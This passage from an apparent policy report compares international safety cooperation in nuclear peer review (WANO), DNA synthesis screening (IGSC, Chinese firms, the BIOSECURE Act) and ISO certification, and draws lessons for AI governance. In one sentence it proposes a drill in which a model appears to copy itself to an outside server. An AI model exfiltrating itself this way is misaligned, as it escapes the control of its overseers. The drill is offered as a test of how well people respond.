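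At Zaporizhzhia, it is also unclear whom WANO should deal with. European regulators declared Energoatom the plant's only legitimate licensee (World Nuclear News, *Regulators back Ukraine for Zaporizhzhia ownership*). The plant's Russian-installed management announced in December 2025 that it had finished adopting the structure of Rosenergoatom, Rosatom's operating company, and that all staff had passed Russian certification (Interfax, *Zaporozhye NPP completes transfer of its organizational structure*, 2025). If a team from Paris asked the Russian managers for access, it would seem to recognise their authority, and Ukraine would not accept a team from Moscow. The plant may need a peer review more than any other, but WANO does not appear to have carried one out there since the occupation began.

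Ukraine's Energoatom completed self-evaluations on WANO's model at its three other plants in late 2025 and planned to begin WANO's continuous monitoring there in 2026. Staff are more likely than outsiders to miss familiar faults when evaluating their own plant, but martial law limits what outsiders can do.

Reviews of Russian plants have continued. A team from the Moscow Centre prepared in June 2026 for an autumn review of the Rostov plant, according to EnergyLand's *Rostov plant prepares for peer review*. It is less clear whether Western reviewers still go. Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair* (2026) lists people from plants in Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus, but no Western country, at the Moscow Centre's April 2026 meeting on repair documents. Soldatov's slides note that the Ukrainian plants and some other East European ones had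 changed their status at the centre.

WANO may therefore be more united on its board than in its daily work. A Chinese or Indian engineer can find a fault at a Russian plant as well as a French engineer can. But if the Moscow Centre reviews its own members with little help from the other centres, it could gradually relax its standards, and this would be hard for anyone else to notice because the reports are secret.

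### Whether AI developers are in a similar position

Nuclear operators suffered from one another's accidents, did not compete for customers across borders, and ran plants that visitors could inspect. AI developers only partly meet these conditions.

An accident at one American AI company could lead Congress to impose strict rules on all of them, so each American developer depends to some extent on the others' safety. The connection between American and Chinese developers is weaker. If an American company's AI agent wiped a customer's files, a Chinese competitor might gain business, but both would suffer if someone used a model to start a pandemic. Rivals therefore have more reason to cooperate against catastrophes than against ordinary failures. Only developers who think a catastrophe is plausible will find that reason persuasive, and most nuclear operators were convinced only after two real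 accidents.

A government could strengthen the connection at home by making AI developers share the cost of one another's accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor owners, but it could not easily impose the same rule on a foreign rival.

Competition is a larger obstacle. A power company in Pennsylvania loses no customers when it helps a Russian plant prevent fires. AI developers often compete for the same customers, and a reviewer from a competitor could learn valuable methods. Export controls add to the difficulty, because an American reviewer might need a licence to give technical advice to a listed Chinese company.

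WANO's practice suggests a partial solution. Companies that build reactors do compete for foreign orders, and WANO's reviewers do not examine reactor design. Reviewers of AI companies could similarly exclude training methods and examine how a company protects its models from theft, responds to incidents and treats employees who raise concerns. They would then miss any danger from the training itself, much as WANO's reviewers could overlook a badly placed plant.

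Some researchers doubt that anyone can inspect AI, because software is intangible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that developing frontier models takes very expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. That helps an inspector find a data centre, but a peer reviewer has to judge how people work, and could borrow the simulator exercise from Akkuyu. Reviewers might stage an emergency in which a model appears to be copying itself to an outside server, then watch who notices, how quickly they respond and whether anyone present has the authority to shut the model down.

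Reviewers would also need an agreed description of good practice. WANO's teams have one, based on decades of running reactors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists unclear safety goals, opaque models and sensitive information among the difficulties of regulating AI. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders check whether a developer follows its own published framework. Such reviews would not need a common standard, but a developer that promised little would pass easily.

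AI reviews would have to be more frequent than nuclear ones. A visit every four years is useful for a reactor because reactors change slowly, but a leading AI company may replace its best model several times a year.

American power companies had reviewed one another through INPO for almost ten years before WANO existed. AI developers in the United States and China could also start with reviews within their own countries, preferably using the same written criteria, and exchange a few reviewers once each side had seen that visiting reviewers didn't leak secrets.

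## Screening of synthetic DNA orders by Chinese and Western firms

A laboratory that needs a gene can send the gene's sequence to a company, which makes the DNA chemically and ships it, often to another country. Most orders are for ordinary research, but someone could misuse the service to rebuild a dangerous virus. Many manufacturers therefore screen both the orders and the customers. In 2009 five competing companies, one of them Chinese, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common way to do this.

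The DNA companies' consortium is a closer precedent for AI developers than the nuclear operators' association, whose members could help one another without losing customers. DNA companies sell the same product in the same markets, and a company that screens orders pays for work its competitors can skip.

### How competitors came to agree

A few American companies screened orders in the early 2000s, before anyone had agreed how to do it. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist had a small fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London house. The companies probably took this as a warning that one misused order could damage the whole industry, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. They also hoped to influence regulation. Congress had worded a 2004 law on smallpox so broadly that manufacturers feared committing a serious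 crime by filling an innocent order.

An industry consortium formed in 2006 but relied on volunteers and became inactive. A second group, founded by German companies, drafted a code under which human experts would examine doubtful orders. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a rival system that was faster and cheaper because it left out the experts. Critics replied that many companies already exceeded this standard, and the two manufacturers withdrew the proposal by September. In November they founded the IGSC with Blue Heron, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript, and its protocol required human review.

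GeneArt and DNA2.0 accepted a more expensive method than they had wanted, which is fairly good evidence that pressure from other companies changed their behavior. The agreement may have changed little for many other firms. Epstein and colleagues note that the German code, which closely resembled the consortium's protocol, matched what many providers were already doing.

### What members agree to do

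Under the protocol, a member compares every order with a shared database of regulated pathogens and with public genetic databases. If software finds a worrying match, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, find out more about the customer or refuse. Members supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories, and don't sell it to resellers who won't identify the final users. They keep screening records for at least eight years.

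Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 companies for *Screening State of Play* and found that consortium members valued the shared database, which saves them from building their own, and a channel for reporting suspicious orders to one another. New companies also learned from experienced ones. These benefits give a company a reason to stay even if it cares little about the risk to outsiders, but not much reason to screen carefully.

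### Chinese members and the 80 per cent figure

*World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the founding announcement of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, lists GenScript among the five founders. GenScript has its headquarters in China and was still a member in 2026, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026). The gene synthesis unit of BGI, a large Chinese genetics company, had joined by April 2017 (International Gene Synthesis Consortium, 2017). BGI's chief business officer praised the consortium's leadership in biosecurity and mentioned the growing market in China and the rest of Asia. It is unclear whether BGI is still a member.

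The five founders said that together they had about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Berman counts 36 members and also puts their share of the global market at about 80 per cent. The share could have stayed the same because new manufacturers appeared outside the group as quickly as others joined, or later writers may have repeated an old estimate. Either way, the figure is rough and originally came from the industry itself.

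Even an accurate figure for the consortium's market share would be a poor measure of safety. Legitimate researchers usually choose a supplier on price and quality, but someone planning an attack can look for the one with the weakest screening. If a fifth of the market lies outside the consortium, they still have many suppliers to try.

### Which came first, private or public rules

Private screening came before government guidance in all four places below, although the gap in the United States was very short.

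| Place | Private screening | Government action on screening |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Consortium protocol, November 2009 | Draft guidance eight days later, final version in October 2010 |
| European Union | German companies' code, November 2009 | Binding rules proposed in December 2025 |
| United Kingdom | University of Edinburgh's Genome Foundry in the consortium by April 2017 | Voluntary guidance, October 2024 |
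| China | GenScript a founding member in 2009, BGI a member by April 2017 | A general biosecurity law in 2020, with no screening guidance known as of April 2026 |

American officials had been working on guidance since 2007, so they did not simply copy the consortium's protocol. But the consortium found their draft largely consistent with its own rules. The final guidance, from the US health department (HHS), was voluntary, and some people in the industry thought it recommended less than companies already did. The government later influenced the protocol too, as the consortium rewrote it in 2017, partly to help companies follow the guidance, and again in 2024 to match newer American policy.

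A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers, from April 2025, to buy DNA only from companies that declared that they screened orders. Berman cites an estimate that such researchers make up about three-quarters of American customers, so a foreign supplier would have had a strong reason to comply. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the framework within months. Epstein and colleagues think his order cancelled it, while Berman thinks the framework stays in force until officials replace it. No replacement had appeared by June 2026, and some researchers didn't know which rules applied to them.

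California refers directly to the private protocol. Its public universities keep a list of suppliers that meet the consortium's criteria, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. A US Senate bill would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the country to screen orders.

China does not yet require all DNA synthesis firms to screen orders as GenScript and BGI do. Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening*, want the state to build its own screening system. Their main concern is that tools based on American guidance also check customers against American export control lists. A Chinese laboratory could therefore be refused harmless DNA because of US foreign policy. They also ask whether sending Chinese customers' orders abroad complies with China's data security laws.

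The complaint about customer lists is fair. The consortium's members check customers against sanctions lists, including the US Treasury's, so Chinese scientists can reasonably see the protocol as partly an instrument of American policy. One answer is to keep a common list of dangerous sequences and let each country decide which customers to exclude. Disagreements about particular laboratories would remain, but companies on both sides could screen orders for the same pathogens.

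### ISO 20688-2 and IBBIS

American and Chinese specialists both worked on ISO 20688-2, a standard for the production and quality control of synthetic double-stranded DNA. ISO (2024) published the standard in March 2024, and it includes biosecurity requirements. BGI (2024) announced that its research arm had co-led the work. The US standards agency NIST led the American group advising the responsible ISO committee.

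The screening clause is weaker than the consortium's protocol. It states that producers "should use a sequence screening mechanism", and in ISO's drafting rules "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. If doubts about an order remain after a further check, the producer "may choose" to refuse it or report it. However, producers that decide to make pathogen DNA must follow guidelines on legitimate use. A company could probably claim to meet the standard while screening less thoroughly than a consortium member, but a government without its own experts could cite the standard in law.

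ISO has begun to consider a separate part on screening, ISO 20688-3. It was still at the preliminary stage in June 2026 (ISO, 2026), so a finished standard is probably years away.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), launched in 2024, tries to make screening cheaper by giving manufacturers free, open-source software and help with checking customers. A company anywhere can use the software without joining the consortium. IBBIS also brings companies, governments and scientists together to improve the ISO standard. It grew out of a 2020 proposal by the World Economic Forum and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. SecureDNA, another free system, compares orders with its database in encrypted form. This should ease some of the Chinese concern about confidential data, but it would not settle whose list of forbidden customers applies.

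### Cost, undercutting and the lack of audits

The largest cost of screening is expert staff, who examine false alarms and decide whether unfamiliar laboratories are genuine. Free software doesn't remove this cost, and because the price of DNA has fallen steadily, salaries take a growing share of the revenue from each order. Companies told the US government in 2020 that an official, annotated database of dangerous sequences would be one of the best ways to reduce the cost.

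A company that does not screen can charge less and ship sooner. This is the temptation to defect in the safety game described earlier, and the consortium has no penalty for outsiders. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required sellers in the state to meet standards at least as strict as the consortium's. He objected to the programme's cost and to the disadvantage Californian companies would face while other places had different rules.

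Zhang's survey of China's DNA synthesis industry, reported in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2025), found very low profit margins and concern about the cost of compulsory screening. Companies applied high standards to international orders and low standards to domestic ones. Some also relied too heavily on the customer's identity when deciding whether to accept an order.

The finding in Zhang's slides that Chinese companies screen domestic orders less carefully than foreign ones is probably the most revealing evidence about Chinese practice. If companies screened mainly because they feared a pandemic, they would have no reason to be less careful at home, since a virus released in China could spread anywhere. The difference makes more sense if they screen because of foreign buyers and export rules. But the slides don't include the number of companies that answered or whether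 any belonged to the consortium, so GenScript and BGI may treat both kinds of order alike.

Outsiders have little way to find out whether companies screen DNA orders properly. A company has to show that it can screen orders before it joins the consortium, but nobody has to test it again, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a report from EBRC, an American association of engineering biologists. Independent tests have found gaps in screening, including at consortium members, although the consortium called one of these tests misleading.

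Government programmes have not filled the gap. The 2024 American framework let companies declare their own compliance. President Biden had told two agencies to develop ways of verifying and stress-testing it, but they had not finished when the Trump administration cancelled his order in January 2025. A working group that began inside the consortium is trying to agree on common test material for members' systems, but had issued none by June 2026. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, argues that even compulsory screening would amount to a voluntary guideline if nobody audited companies or punished violations. This somewhat overstates the case, because a legal duty can also influence lawsuits and insurance, but neither helps much if nobody discovers the violation.

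### BGI and the BIOSECURE Act

The US Commerce Department put two BGI subsidiaries on its Entity List in July 2020 over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. It added three more BGI units in March 2023, including BGI Research, citing surveillance and the risk that China's military would benefit. A year after its listing, BGI Research celebrated its part in the ISO standard. Being listed did not end its work on the standard, just as it did not end Huawei's work on 5G standards.

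It is less certain what the consortium can share with a listed company. Its protocol is public, so sharing it causes no difficulty. Its database is for members only, and the American exclusion for standards work may not cover it. A cautious consortium could ask for legal advice before giving a listed company access, even though much of the information comes from public sources.

Congress then turned from exports to federal purchases with the BIOSECURE Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence law. According to Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026), the Act restricts federal contracts and grants involving products or services from a "biotechnology company of concern". For example, an agency may not hire a contractor that uses such a company's equipment to carry out the contract.

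Earlier versions of the bill named BGI, its affiliates MGI and Complete Genomics, and two other Chinese companies. The final text names none, but it automatically covers companies on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies (Latham & Watkins, *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law*). BGI and MGI were on that list when the bill was nearing passage (Covington, *BIOSECURE Act Moves Closer to Enactment with Inclusion in FY 2026 NDAA*, 2025). The White House budget office must publish a first list of further companies within a year of the law's enactment (Goodwin, *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE*, 2025), so by 18 December 2026. Existing contracts with companies added later are protected for five years.

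BGI and MGI objected to being included in the BIOSECURE Act when Congress first debated it in 2024. In *The final BIOSECURE Act*, Van der Kley expects threatened companies to make their operations look less Chinese, and thinks American contractors may avoid BGI's equipment even where the law permits its use.

The act could weaken the main reason Chinese companies have to screen. If foreign customers keep their standards high, a company that loses American customers has less to gain from careful screening. It can't win them back by screening better, because the law concerns its ties to the Chinese state. Supporters of the act worry that Beijing could obtain Americans' genetic data, and Congress may reasonably consider that more important than the effect on screening. But it could have reduced that effect by treating the sale of synthetic DNA separately from the sequencing of patients' genes.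 How much the act weakens screening now depends largely on whether the budget office lists companies such as GenScript that sell large amounts of DNA abroad.

GenScript has stayed in the consortium for 17 years, through a trade war and repeated American restrictions on Chinese technology. This shows that a Chinese company and its Western competitors can keep a costly shared safety commitment while their governments are hostile to each other. It doesn't show that they carry it out equally well, since nobody publishes comparable results.

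### How far AI developers could copy the consortium

Governments had already listed dangerous pathogens and restricted who could have them, so the consortium of DNA companies could combine existing lists into a database. AI developers have no comparable list of forbidden requests, and the same question about a computer network may come from a criminal or from someone defending the network.

Customer checks would be easier for AI developers to copy. American and Chinese developers could each require proof of identity before giving anyone access to a model's most dangerous abilities, without revealing how they trained it. Government buyers could favour developers that did this, as the White House tried to do with DNA companies. But while a DNA company can decide whether to fill each order, a developer that publishes its model's weights can't check who uses the model afterwards.

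## ISO certification, from environmental management to AI management

Environmental management is easier to study than DNA screening because ISO's surveys count certificates by country and some governments require factories to report their pollution. Researchers have used these figures to test whether trade spreads a voluntary standard across borders and whether firms that adopt it then pollute less.

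Trade seems to spread the certificates, and China now has more than half of those in ISO's survey. The evidence that certified firms pollute less is weaker, especially for China. ISO and IEC have since built their main AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, on the same model.

### What an ISO 14001 certificate involves

ISO introduced its environmental management standard, ISO 14001, in 1996. To be certified, a company must write an environmental policy, set measurable targets, put a senior manager in charge and train its staff. It must also commit to obeying local environmental law, even where officials don't enforce it. But the company chooses its own targets, and the standard sets no limit on pollution.

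An outside auditor checks these arrangements and returns every year. ISO does not issue certificates or approve the auditors, as its *How to verify an accredited certification* explains. National accreditation bodies approve the auditors. Berliner and Prakash (2013), in *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*, cite an estimate from 2000 that the management system and its audit cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site. They also report a weakness: auditing firms may also sell consultancy, and anecdotes suggest that auditors rarely fail the companies that pay them.

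### How trade spreads the standard

In *Racing to the Bottom?*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged firms to adopt ISO 14001 if their country's major export markets had already adopted it. Critics of globalisation have long feared the opposite effect, that countries will relax their environmental rules to attract business.

The pressure to certify comes largely from buyers. General Motors, Ford and BMW require their overseas suppliers to hold the certificate. World Trade Organization rules make it hard for a government to refuse imports because of how a factory made them, but a private company can choose its suppliers.

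Berliner and Prakash measured this pressure more closely in 129 countries between 1997 and 2009. For each country, they took the number of certificates in every export market and weighted it by that market's share of the country's exports:

*export pressure = the sum, over all markets, of certificates in the market × share of exports going there*

For example, based on certificate counts from the British professional body IEMA (2017), a country that exported only to Japan would score 27,372, and one that exported only to the United States would score 5,582. A country that split its exports evenly between the two would score 16,477.

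The researchers compared these scores with the number of certificates in the exporting country a year later, allowing for income, total trade and lasting differences between countries. Export pressure increased certification only where control of corruption was weak, which they treat as a sign that environmental law is poorly enforced. They argue that a foreign buyer can rely on the law in a country that enforces it, but a factory whose competitors can bribe inspectors has to reassure the buyer in some other way.

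The effect was modest. For a country about as corrupt as Nigeria or Paraguay was in 2009 and average in other respects, moving from low to high export pressure (from one standard deviation below the mean to one above) was associated with about 3.3 additional certificates. The same change in pressure from foreign investors was associated with about 1.7. Half the observations were of countries with 18 certificates or fewer, so the effect is noticeable for a small economy, but we can't use it to estimate how many of China's certificates came from exports.

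The measure also probably understates American demand. Few sites in the United States hold the certificate, but American carmakers and Boeing have pressed their suppliers to get it. When Berliner and Prakash adjusted the counts for the size of each economy, the result for exports held, but the result for investment was less stable. Prakash and Potoski (2007) had earlier studied multinationals as a second way the standard spreads, in *Investing Up*.

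This literature has considerable publication bias toward positive findings, but the link between exports and certification remains after correcting for it. The link seems to depend on export markets being rich or well educated, so a large number of certificates in the buyer's country may not be enough.

### More than half the certificates are Chinese

China had 55,316 ISO 14001 certificates in 2007, already the most of any country. IEMA reported 137,230 in China a decade later, and GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 381,019, or 56 per cent of the world total. The United States had 5,582 certificates in IEMA's figures and 5,343 in 2024.

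These figures are rough. The world total more than doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, from 300,410 to 676,232, which suggests a change in who reported rather than a surge in certification. The 2024 figures come from an international database that some certifiers don't use. Germany's accreditation body told certifiers that they need not enter their certificates, and warned that doing so might break accreditation law (DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*). Still, incomplete reporting is unlikely to explain why China has about 70 times as many certificates as the United States.

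Foreign customers are only part of the reason Chinese firms seek ISO 14001 certification. *Influence of Motivations for Seeking ISO 14001 Certification* (Fryxell, Lo and Chung) asked 128 sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou why they had certified. The main reasons given were to comply with regulations, then to improve the firm's reputation, then to improve its environmental performance. *Impacts of ISO 14001 adoption on firm performance* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2015) found that certification helped Chinese firms export, but it raised their sales and costs by similar amounts, so they made no clear financial gain.

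Political hostility has not stopped Chinese firms from getting certified, because a factory in Guangzhou can hire an auditor in China. No American inspector has to visit, and neither government has to agree to anything. The nuclear operators' reviews, by contrast, became much harder to arrange once engineers could not safely or acceptably cross a border. But relying on local auditors means that a foreign buyer depends on an auditor it may know little about.

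### Whether certified firms pollute less

The studies of Chinese firms do not answer this directly. He and colleagues measured sales, costs and exports, while Fryxell and colleagues relied on what managers said about their own systems. *Does the selection of ISO 14001 registrars matter?* came closer to testing the auditors. It checked the environmental policy statements of 106 Chinese sites, the easiest part of the system to get right, against the standard's requirements. Sites with better-regarded auditors conformed slightly better, but their managers did not report that the policy worked any better in practice.

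Evidence from other countries is more encouraging. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. Berliner and Prakash also cite research on 236 Mexican firms, where adopters complied better with the law, and on 316 American electronics plants, where adopters released less toxic waste. Well-managed firms may be more likely to seek certification, so some of the difference probably existed beforehand.

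Researchers have also looked for an effect on whole countries. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, found that 1 per cent more certificates was associated with 0.064 per cent less sulphur dioxide, but found no significant effect on water pollution. Preliminary work by the Standards Council of Canada, covering 83 countries over more than two decades, links 1 per cent more certificates to 0.14 per cent lower greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP, according to *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026) by EVS, the Estonian standards body. If both relationships were causal and held for large changes, doubling the number of certificates would cut sulphur dioxide by about 4 per cent and greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP by about 9 per cent. However, standards bodies have an interest in the second finding, and countries that certify more may also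 be doing other things to cut emissions.

The Canadian researchers found the strongest relationship in countries with good governance and effective enforcement. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, similarly concluded that the standard's effect on pollution depends on how strict a country's own regulation is. According to the findings on trade, however, foreign buyers do most to spread the certificate where enforcement is weak, which may be where it has the least effect.

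### Responsible Care, a code without auditors

The American chemical industry tried a voluntary programme with no outside auditors. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Five years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

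In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the reports that American factories must file on their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit. They then checked whether members improved on that estimate faster than non-members.

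In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than the rest of the industry. Companies that polluted more than expected were also more likely to be members. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant under a stricter method that removed lasting differences between companies, but that method relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. This is good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed them down.

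Without the comparison, Responsible Care would have looked like a success. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a typical member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier. The programme might also have prevented accidents or had other benefits that the emissions data don't capture.

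King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's reviews. The nuclear institute twice gave its assessments to the federal regulator, which shut down a plant in one case. They suggest that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can find out what a member is doing and impose a penalty.

The chemical industry replied in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The trade magazine Chemical Processing later called the addition of mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable". In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that successful programmes tend to have outside pressure and often use third parties to check compliance. He cites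 a federal report that credited his research with helping to reform Responsible Care. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether the audited version did better.

### SC 42, the international committee on AI

ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on AI standards, SC 42, in 2017. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American standards institute, ANSI, runs its secretariat, and its first chair was a senior director at Huawei at the time.

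Neither the United States nor China can block a draft alone, but European countries could if enough voted together. Büthe and Mattli's finding that European interests tend to prevail at ISO and IEC may therefore hold for AI too.

American AI companies are better represented in SC 42 than when Cihon wrote. OpenAI now takes part in its work, according to the company's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

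SC 42 has written several documents on testing, including technical reports on bias in AI systems and on the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they keep working when their inputs change. The committee has also been developing a series on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119, with a part on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A shared method would make two laboratories' results easier to compare, but it would not establish which results make a system too dangerous to release.

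SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, fourteen months after the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Experts from the two countries completed a common text during a serious dispute over the same technology. China adopted the text as a national standard, GB/T 45081, in 2024. Agreement was probably easier because the standard covers how companies organise themselves and contains little about what their models may do.

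### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of a company

The standard applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The organisation's managers must adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what. The organisation must then assess the risks of its AI systems, choose how to address those risks and consider how the systems could affect individuals and society. It must also keep records, monitor the results, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

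An annex lists 38 controls, according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*. They cover matters such as data quality and what the company tells its users. The company writes a "statement of applicability" listing the controls it uses and explaining why it left out any others. A separate ISO standard covers most of technical security.

Certification starts with an audit of the company's documents. A second audit checks whether the company does what they describe, and the auditors return for a shorter check in each of the next two years, according to an outline from the accounting firm KPMG (2026). These auditors had no rules specific to AI until July 2025, when ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for certifiers. Certifiers must be competent to judge subjects such as data quality, ethics and transparency, according to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing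 AI management systems* (2025).

Certification is more demanding than the original Responsible Care, because an outside auditor checks the company's records and interviews its staff. But like that programme, ISO/IEC 42001 regulates procedures and leaves the results largely to the company.

### What the certificate leaves out

Suppose a developer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 finds that its new model might help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The standard requires the developer to record the risk, decide what to do about it and make someone responsible for it. It doesn't specify which tests to run or what score would make the model too dangerous to release. If the developer sets a lenient threshold and follows its own procedure, it can release the model and keep its certificate.

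A less careful developer might never test its model for dangerous biological capabilities. An auditor could ask why the developer's risk assessment ignored biology, but the standard doesn't list dangerous capabilities that every developer must check for, and the auditor doesn't normally test the model.

The certificate may not cover the riskiest work either, because the company defines its scope. One held by the Danish company Auditdata covers its use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes. It also states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". A frontier developer could likewise certify the service it sells to businesses and leave out its experimental models, and a customer who saw only the logo would not know they were excluded.

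ISO 14001 also certifies procedures rather than results, but governments partly made up for this by limiting pollution and requiring factories to measure it. Few governments do anything similar for AI models' dangerous abilities, and AI has no equivalent of the toxic release records that let King and Lenox check the chemical industry's claims. If the environmental findings carry over, ISO/IEC 42001 will help most in countries that already supervise AI developers well.

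### Who has certified

Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and IBM's Granite models, the software company UiPath and Singapore's Changi Airport followed, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. An airport and an AI laboratory have very different risks, which suggests that the requirements are general. The market for audits is also growing, and in February 2026 the German certifier DQS (2026) won American accreditation to issue the certificates.

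Uptake by country is harder to measure. GlobalSTD's summary of the 2024 survey covers 16 management standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. China's record with ISO 14001 makes rapid growth there likely, since the country has many experienced certifiers and a national version of ISO/IEC 42001. But a large number of Chinese certificates would not by itself show that models there had become safer.

### European law and American policy

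Law could make AI standards matter more. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If a company follows a harmonised standard, which is one that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal, regulators will presume that the company meets the parts of the Act the standard covers. The same rules apply to a Chinese company that sells such a system in Europe, so the Act could spread AI standards much as pressure from export markets spread ISO 14001, with a legal penalty added.

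ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't yet give companies this advantage. It is also a European standard, as EVS notes, but this status alone does not create the presumption. The Act mainly addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights, whereas a management standard lets each organisation start from its own objectives. CEN and CENELEC therefore began work on a separate quality-management standard for the Act.

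The European standards are late. The Commission asked for them by April 2025, and the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of these rules until December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices until August 2028. Standards for high-risk uses would do little to address the dangerous abilities of general-purpose models, which the Act covers under separate rules.

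American policy has concentrated on who controls the standards. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety and asked for a new plan, which drew more than 8,700 public comments, according to Faveri and colleagues. In the resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It directed the Commerce and State departments to use America's position in standards bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. In February 2026 the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, partly to strengthen American leadership in international bodies.

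There are good reasons to oppose a standard that makes mass surveillance easier, and the plan is for officials to compete inside these bodies rather than leave them. This approach works less well for safety. Outvoting China on facial recognition may gain American companies a market, but if the United States outvotes China on a test for dangerous models, Chinese developers can ignore the result because ISO can't make anyone use its standards.

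### Appia and evidence that passes down the supply chain

Faveri and colleagues refer to a collection of more than 1,400 international AI and AI-related standards, many of them too general for auditors to apply consistently. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation to turn such standards into criteria that assessors can check. Appia plans two layers of public specifications, one explaining what a standard requires of a particular kind of system or company and the other explaining how to assess it.

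Appia's executive director, Craig Shank, co-wrote the report by Faveri and colleagues. Google's charitable arm funded the report, and Google is a member of Appia. Some of the people who described the confusion are therefore also offering the solution, though that doesn't make the confusion any less real.

The most useful part of the plan is that companies could reuse one another's evidence instead of each examining the whole system from scratch. Suppose a hospital buys software that sorts patients by urgency and runs on an OpenAI model. OpenAI would show that the model meets the relevant specifications. The software company would rely on that evidence and assess only what it had added, such as the medical data and the instructions to the model. The hospital would then check how its staff use the product.

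This depends on the evidence staying accurate as it passes down the chain. If the software company retrains the model on patient records, or OpenAI replaces it with a new version, the original results may no longer apply. Later assessors therefore need to know exactly what was tested. OpenAI's list of what a frontier assessment should disclose would help, because it includes the system's version, the tools it could use, the methods testers used to draw out its abilities and the checks they made on the results.

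Appia could also give companies a financial reason to take part. The insurance start-up Armilla AI joined because shared criteria would help insurers price the risks of AI. If insurers charged more for systems without good evidence, they would supply some of the outside pressure that Responsible Care originally lacked. They would probably care most about failures that lead to claims from customers, and less about a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover.

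The Linux Foundation named 13 initial members of Appia, none of them Chinese. They include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Siemens and Ericsson from Europe, and Omron and Mitsubishi Electric from Japan. Export controls don't seem to be what prevents Chinese membership. Appia intends to publish its specifications, so the exclusion for standards work in American export controls should cover most of its drafts. Huawei also already belongs to other groups under the Linux Foundation.

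A Chinese developer could follow the specifications without joining, and its customers might eventually require it to follow them. If a European manufacturer built a product on a Chinese model and its buyers wanted evidence for every component, the manufacturer would have to get that evidence from the developer or test the model itself. Carmakers spread ISO 14001 through their suppliers in much the same way. But the buyer would also have to trust whoever assessed the model in China, and the developer would have had no say in the criteria.

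## Frontier AI safety frameworks in the United States and China

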